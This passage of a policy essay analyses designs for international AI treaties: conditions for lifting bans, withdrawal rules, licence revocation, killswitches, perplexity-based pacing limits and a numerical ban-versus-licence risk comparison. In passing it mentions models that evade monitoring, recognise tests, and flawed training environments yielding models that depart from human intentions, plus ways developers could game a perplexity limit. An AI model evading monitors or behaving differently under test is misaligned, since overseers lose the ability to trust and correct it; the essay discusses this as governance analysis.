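A proof would be stronger evidence than any number of audits, but nobody can yet state exactly what to prove, so the lack of a proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Scientific consensus is easier to measure, but experts can agree and be wrong. Under the 2025 wording, experts would also have to predict that superintelligence "will be done safely", which depends on developers' behavior as well as on whether the methods work.

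In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre includes a reason for lifting a ban that has nothing to do with safety. In his example, the United States pauses first and tells other countries that it may resume if they refuse to follow. This condition is easy to check and may help get a pause started. But it would end the pause because another country is being reckless, which is when the danger is greatest.

Each added condition makes a ban harder to lift. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, and say leaders may wish to add progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. If a treaty had five independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3 per cent. A drafter who wants the ban to end should limit the list to conditions that address what makes building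 the system unsafe, and deal with unemployment elsewhere.

Somebody has to certify that the conditions are met. Neither developers nor the enforcement agency should decide, because developers would gain from certification and the agency might lose its purpose. A separate scientific panel could judge the technical tests and publish any dissent. Governments should judge public support themselves, because it is a political question.

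### Votes, reviews and expiry dates

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model than the whaling moratorium for a rule that has to change. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. The member countries can then adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the list. They try to agree unanimously, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice. It binds even the countries that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

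The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned that into a complete phase-out by 1996. Members could still permit small amounts for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments. Members would adjust the compute cap by vote after each scientific review, but they would have to ratify any change to the treaty's purpose. The comparison is limited because the hardest decision under an AI ban would be to relax it, while the ozone adjustments made the rules stricter as substitutes appeared. Companies with substitutes to sell had reason to support those adjustments.

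MIRI's two published drafts differ greatly on who could raise the compute cap. In the earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency's director-general proposes a new threshold, and a 15-member council decides by majority vote if its members can't agree. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap, but an amendment fails if a single country rejects it. The later draft lets either the United States or China block any increase indefinitely.

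Six votes seem too few to open the top tier, but giving one government a permanent veto seems to go too far. A treaty could let a simple majority lower the cap but require certification and a two-thirds majority to raise it.

A ban also needs a default for when governments can't agree. Under a sunset clause, it expires on a fixed date unless members renew it. This protects against a ban that outlives its purpose, but a single stubborn member might be able to end it before anyone has solved the safety problem. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final model about 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to safety. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months. A two-year ban could be long enough in the first case but far too short in the second, and nobody knows in advance how productive the research will be.

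A middle course would have avoided the whaling deadlock. If the panel certified that the conditions were met, the cap would rise by a fixed step after six months unless two-thirds of members voted to stop it. Without certification, the ban would continue.

Reviews need to be frequent. The later MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be even shorter. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation fails before the first three-year conference, even with monitoring at half the cost. Annual reviews of the number of chips would be safer.

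### Leaving the treaty

Most arms treaties let a country withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year. Scher and colleagues also chose a year, but they require a country to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it leaves. They had not readily found this condition in earlier treaties. After the country leaves, others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

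A small country might give up its chips, but the United States or China probably wouldn't. A government that has decided to race for more capable AI has strong reason to keep its chips, and the other members would have to take them by force. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

The year's notice still gives the other countries a year to negotiate or prepare if inspectors stay until the last day. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a country that expelled inspectors when it gave notice could finish a training run of that size before its withdrawal took effect.

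Some stronger measures would work without the departing country's help. Scher and colleagues mention killswitches that let the United States and China turn off each other's clusters, chips that need regular approval from several countries, and data centres placed in third countries, which could seize them. Each would make leaving harder, but would also let a rival disrupt a country's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute. A treaty could limit that danger by applying these controls only to the largest clusters.

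### Taking back a licence

Regulators need a way to stop licensed work before anyone has proved wrongdoing. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft lets the agency pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, until the agency considers it safe. It also treats a run below the ban threshold as approved if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. An unanswered application for a top-tier licence should instead count as refused. Licences should also expire after a year or two, so that a regulator with doubts only has to decline to renew.

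*Keep the Future Human* requires a killswitch that nobody can remove, even for AGI that isn't capable enough to be banned. To check that shutdown works in practice, a regulator could make each developer switch its system off for a few hours every year while inspectors watch. The drill would also show which customers couldn't manage without the system. If a hospital or a power company couldn't, the regulator could require it to keep an older model ready. Customers' dependence on the system would then be less likely to prevent the regulator from revoking its licence.

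Custody of the weights matters most, because nobody can prove that a deleted model has no surviving copies. A treaty could require developers to keep top-tier weights encrypted at a few guarded sites, with the key split between the developer and the regulator so that neither could start a new copy alone. The treaty would also have to ban publishing the weights, because nobody could recall them later.

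Delaying a model's use can also help. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Regulators would have that long to find a fault before the model could help build, or try to influence, its successor.

### When to halt

People who agree that AI development must stop somewhere disagree about where. MIRI wants to stop development below the level of the strongest existing models, potentially for decades. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred version of *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, large numbers of these expert-level systems would spend the pause on alignment research, monitored by independently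 trained AIs. If they didn't solve alignment, the pause could continue indefinitely.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two main objections that the plan's supporters have to a complete and lasting halt. They argue that it will almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment for diplomacy, and that the longer it lasts, the more likely a secret project is to succeed. If an agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting five years would be 77 per cent, but its chance of lasting twenty would be only 36 per cent. On this view, researchers should use the time while the agreement lasts, and stronger AI would help them get more done.

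The AI Futures Project also argues that a month gained late in development is worth more than one gained early, because going too fast is riskier by then and the AI helpers are better. In the calibration of Gan's model, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. Bostrom's concern for people alive today leads him to a similar plan. He would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

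Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to stop just short of that point may overshoot it. Halting late is also dangerous because a powerful system adds risk every month that people run it, even if nobody trains a stronger one. In Gan's scenario, half of the total danger comes from running systems and half from building them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, thinks alignment is probably solvable but doesn't expect researchers to solve it in time.

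The dispute is over whether any AI is both strong enough to do the hard parts of safety research and weak enough for people to control. An early halt lets governments find out gradually, because they can permit one more step if research needs stronger models, but they can't return to a world where nobody has built an AI too strong to control. That advantage lasts only as long as the agreement does, so an early halt depends more than a late one on chip limits and withdrawal rules that hold for decades.

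## Combining the two and choosing between them

Most published plans combine licences with a ban at a higher level. *Keep the Future Human* also proposes strict liability, as a financial deterrent just below the ban, for anyone who builds a highly general, capable and autonomous system. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply instead if the system were weak, narrow or passive, if an approved safety case showed negligible risk, or if its training compute were no more than a tenth of the cap. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the compute exemption would cover runs of 10^26 FLOP at most. A company could still seek approval for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but unless it qualified for another exemption, it would be liable for any harm the system caused, even if it was not at fault.

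Drafters can also combine licences and bans over time, starting with one and moving to the other. The order matters because negotiations can stall, leaving the first rule in place.

### Three ways to phase in the rules

Aguirre would stop the largest training runs first and build the institutions afterwards. In his example, the US government asks every company that is based or does business in the United States, or uses American-made chips, not to start a training run above 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, companies would have to register large runs and chip makers would have to meet new hardware requirements. Any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would need regular permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive requests for more computation, along with data on the chips' work. The United States, China and other countries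 that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips. Finally, the hardware would report directly to the agency, and the compute cap would become law in every member state.

This order is fast because a president can ask companies to stop without waiting for Congress or the Chinese government. But a request has no legal force, and the hardware checks could come a year later. In that year, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP about 75 days before the checks began.

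Scher and colleagues at MIRI would work in the other direction. They call their treaty an end goal that nobody will implement tomorrow, and Appendix C of their paper sets out stages for building up to it. Gradual adoption gives governments time to learn whether they can trust each other's declarations before they give anything up. But Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development. Each month of delay also adds stronger models to those the treaty would leave in use. A staged treaty therefore needs fixed dates for each stage.

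The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a trigger in 2026. The US government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI or researching how to make further automation safer. The trigger might win over people who doubt that AI research will ever become that automated, since they would expect to give up nothing.

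IFP's trigger is weaker than a licence condition because IFP does not set the thresholds or choose the incentives. A trigger can also act late. If the threshold is research at three times the normal speed, and officials need six months to confirm that a company has passed it, the company makes 18 months' worth of normal progress in the meantime. Confirmation could take a while, judging by the argument over whether Anthropic has passed its own twofold threshold.

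The preparations IFP recommends would help with any kind of treaty. They include at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI, a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify, and joint guidelines with China on rapid gains in capability.

Larsen and Dean (2026) make a similar proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and no more than 15 per cent of that power could go to research on more capable AI. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something stricter and more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

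People in Washington and San Francisco now call most such schemes "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice. He compares pacing to flattening a curve and distinguishes it from a pause, in which progress stops and later resumes. He expects governments to try pacing soon, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

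### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent proposal of this kind on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and they think every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

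Altman and Brockman propose two principles: that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. They add that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

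As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower score. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers already track in pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. He argued that the various methods used to build modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text.

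Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity stays equally strict when pretraining becomes more efficient. If a new method produces the same model with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity is unchanged. Perplexity also improves gradually during training, so a developer can watch it approach the limit and stop. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many pacing schemes.

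It is a less natural measure of danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki himself listed difficulties including the lack of a link to practical tests, the problem of comparing companies, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown lowest score that any model could reach.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could avoid the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text with a Z in it would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might not be able to tell whether an unusual way of splitting words into tokens, or a training goal other than predicting the next token, was cheating or ordinary research.

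Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused methods would build up under the limit, as they would under a ban, and might leak to others. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the delay is worth having unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted this build-up.

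### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem with a limit on loss is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3. Such a limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

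Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make a model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. The limit would give developers a reason to do this.

His last objection is that companies under the limit would work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that Anthropic shares the worry about methods building up in the meantime.

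Larsen and colleagues treat the gap in coverage as an omission that other rules could fix later. Kaplan's last objection is more serious, because a limit that moves work into riskier training could do harm even if everyone obeyed it. OpenAI has already published part of an answer in its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which say that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A treaty that limited perplexity and required this documentation would cover both stages of training.

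Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine this tracking with Dario Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a company uses its most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI. These three measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are harder to audit because models increasingly recognise tests.

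### A ban that opens one step at a time

If every developer has to stop at a limit until somebody shows that the next step is safe, the limit is a conditional prohibition. When the condition is met, the limit rises and a new prohibition applies above it. Governments would decide many times whether to allow slightly more capable AI, and could learn from each step, rather than having to decide in one vote whether to allow superintelligence.

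The weakness is that each step is another chance to make a mistake. If officials had a 95 per cent chance of judging each step correctly, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in ten steps would be about 40 per cent. Small steps make it more likely, but not certain, that an error shows up while people can still correct it.

OpenAI's proposal might equally be a licence, depending on who has to meet the condition. Pachocki wrote that developers should not cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a milestone, which suggests that the limit would move for everyone at once. In Kaplan's summary, companies would each adopt the limits and wait until "their ability" was good enough. On that reading, each company could go ahead when it was ready, and might judge its own readiness. A treaty would have to specify whether the limit moves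 for all companies together or for each one separately.

Several other parts of a law are also missing.

| A treaty needs | What OpenAI has proposed | What a drafter could add |
|---|---|---|
| A limit | No number | A score on a secret text held by an agency, counted per character so that models which split words differently are comparable |
| A test for moving it | "Sufficient safeguards", with early guidelines for safety cases | A list of tests agreed before the limit takes effect |
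| A judge | None named | A scientific panel independent of the developers |
| A penalty | None named | Suspension of the run and loss of access to chips |
| Parties | Frontier developers that agree to it | States, which would bind their own laboratories too |

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of what OpenAI has published so far, because a promise to respect an unstated number restrains nobody. But the two companies agree that there should be shared measures, which gives governments something to build on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company will soon publish concrete policy proposals for pacing. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord, which would give the idea an official setting but leave out China.

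Anthropic has moved closer to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Most of these would be ordinary conditions in a licence. The speed limits would in effect ban one way of developing AI while the rest of the industry remained lawful.

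### Comparing the risks

A government choosing between two drafts can start by asking how each might end in catastrophe. Somebody might break the rules and build a top-tier system. If nobody succeeds in doing that, lawful developers might still build one that goes wrong, either after a ban ends or under a licence. The total risks are

ban: q_B × p_S + (1 − q_B) × p_A

licence: q_L × p_S + (1 − q_L) × p_L

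Here q_B and q_L are the chances that a rule-breaking project succeeds under the ban and under the licence, and p_S is the chance that such a project ends in catastrophe. The risk of lawful building is p_A after the ban and p_L under the licence. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them:

| | Rule-breaker succeeds (q) | Catastrophe if it does (p_S) | Lawful building goes wrong (p_A or p_L) | Total risk |
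|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| Licence | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Licence with safer developers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0725 |

The ban is slightly better than the ordinary licence and clearly worse than the safer one. With the other numbers unchanged, the ban and licensing are equal when p_L is about 0.086. The formulas leave out the chance that a rule-breaking project succeeds harmlessly and a lawful one then goes wrong. Including it would change the first two totals only to 0.108 and 0.123.

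A ban makes lawful building safer but may also make cheating more likely to succeed. It comes out ahead when the first effect is larger:

(1 − q_L) × p_L − (1 − q_B) × p_A > (q_B − q_L) × p_S.

In the first two rows, the left side is 0.079 and the right side is 0.065.

The comparison must also include the deaths caused by waiting. By the earlier estimate, each year of delay leads to the deaths of 0.075 per cent of the people alive today. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, a government can add 0.00075 to the ban's total for each extra year of delay. The ban's lead over the ordinary licence is 0.0136, so about 18 extra years would cancel it.

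But a longer ban also gives rule-breakers more time. If the chance that a rule-breaking project succeeds is 1 per cent a year, it reaches 18 per cent over 20 years, which is the figure in the example. At the same rate, the licence's figure of 5 per cent corresponds to about five years. The next table uses this rate to show how safe building would have to be after a ban for the ban to beat the ordinary licence.

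| Length of ban | Rule-breaker succeeds | Cost of delay | Ban wins if p_A is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 0.75% | 7.2% |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 25 years | 22.2% | 1.9% | No value is low enough |

A ten-year ban would be worthwhile even if safety research cut the risk of building only from 10 per cent to 7, but a 20-year ban would be worthwhile only if research cut it to below 2 per cent. A longer ban therefore makes sense only if inspectors can keep the yearly chance of successful cheating well below 1 per cent, or if the risk from licensed building is much higher than 10 per cent.

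A drafter can apply the comparison to a real text as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a catastrophe and how long the ban is likely to last. A government that fears a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction will have a higher p_S.
2. Estimate q for each draft from its inspections and from the breakout times it allows.
3. Estimate p_L for all the licensed developers together, and p_A from what the exit conditions would prove.
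4. Use a range for each number, and find the value at which the answer changes.
5. If the range lies entirely on one side of that value, the number doesn't affect the choice. If it lies on both sides, look for evidence on that number before arguing about the rest.

### Which beliefs move each side

The most important question is whether licensed developers would be any safer than cheats. If, as Scher and colleagues believe, nobody knows how to make top-tier AI safe, p_L and p_S are the same number, p. The licence risk is then p, however likely cheating is, while the ban risk is q_B × p + (1 − q_B) × p_A. Leaving aside losses from delay, the ban is better whenever waiting lowers the risk at all and cheating is not certain to succeed. If p were 50 per cent, even a 40-year ban would be worthwhile with those losses included, as long as building afterwards carried a risk below about 46 per cent.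 People who hold MIRI's view of alignment are therefore consistent in asking for a ban lasting decades. They would change their minds given evidence that licensed developers can reliably control their systems, but rarely because inspections are imperfect.

Amodei disagrees about several of the numbers. He thinks that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, so his p_L is low. He also believes that a pause is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so his q_B and p_S are high. With p_L at 0.02 and everything else as in the example, the licence risk falls to 0.044. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so a change in p_L is the most likely to change his mind too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that rapid progress since the summer of 2026 has already convinced him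 that safety work needs more time to keep up.

Fear of rule-breakers can favour a licence over a ban, which supporters of a ban may not expect. In the example, the licence becomes the better choice once p_S rises above about 0.60, because cheats are more likely to succeed under a ban. A government that greatly fears a secret project should therefore spend heavily on finding one before it signs a ban. If better inspections cut q_B from 0.18 to 0.05, the ban's total would fall from 0.106 to 0.044.

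Supporters of a licence could improve their case more easily by proposing fewer licences. Five developers with an independent 2 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the example. With two developers, the combined risk is 4 per cent, which would lower the licence's total to 0.063. The gain shrinks if states without a licence respond by starting secret projects.

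People who would neither license nor ban the most capable AI think all the risks are small. If p_S were 0.005 and p_L were 0.001, the total risk under a licence would be about 0.0012. Removing that risk completely would justify only about 19 months of delay, so even a slow licensing process could cause more deaths than it prevented. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would probably also object to using a formula at all, because it treats catastrophe as one event and leaves out how well a society can limit the damage. Lower values of p_S and p_L can represent part of that resilience. Evidence of harm that ordinary defences could not contain would change this group's view.

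The comparison also explains why so many plans mix the two rules. For a weak system, p_L is close to zero and a ban would only cause delay. As systems become more capable, p_L rises, and at some level the two totals are equal. A treaty can license systems below that level, ban those above it, and adjust the threshold when inspections or safety research change the totals.

The better draft may still be unacceptable. The lowest total in the first table is 7.25 per cent, and a regulator who applied the limit of 0.002 per cent a year that the Existential Risk Observatory once suggested would reject both drafts. A government should therefore compare each draft both with the other and with the most risk it is willing to take.
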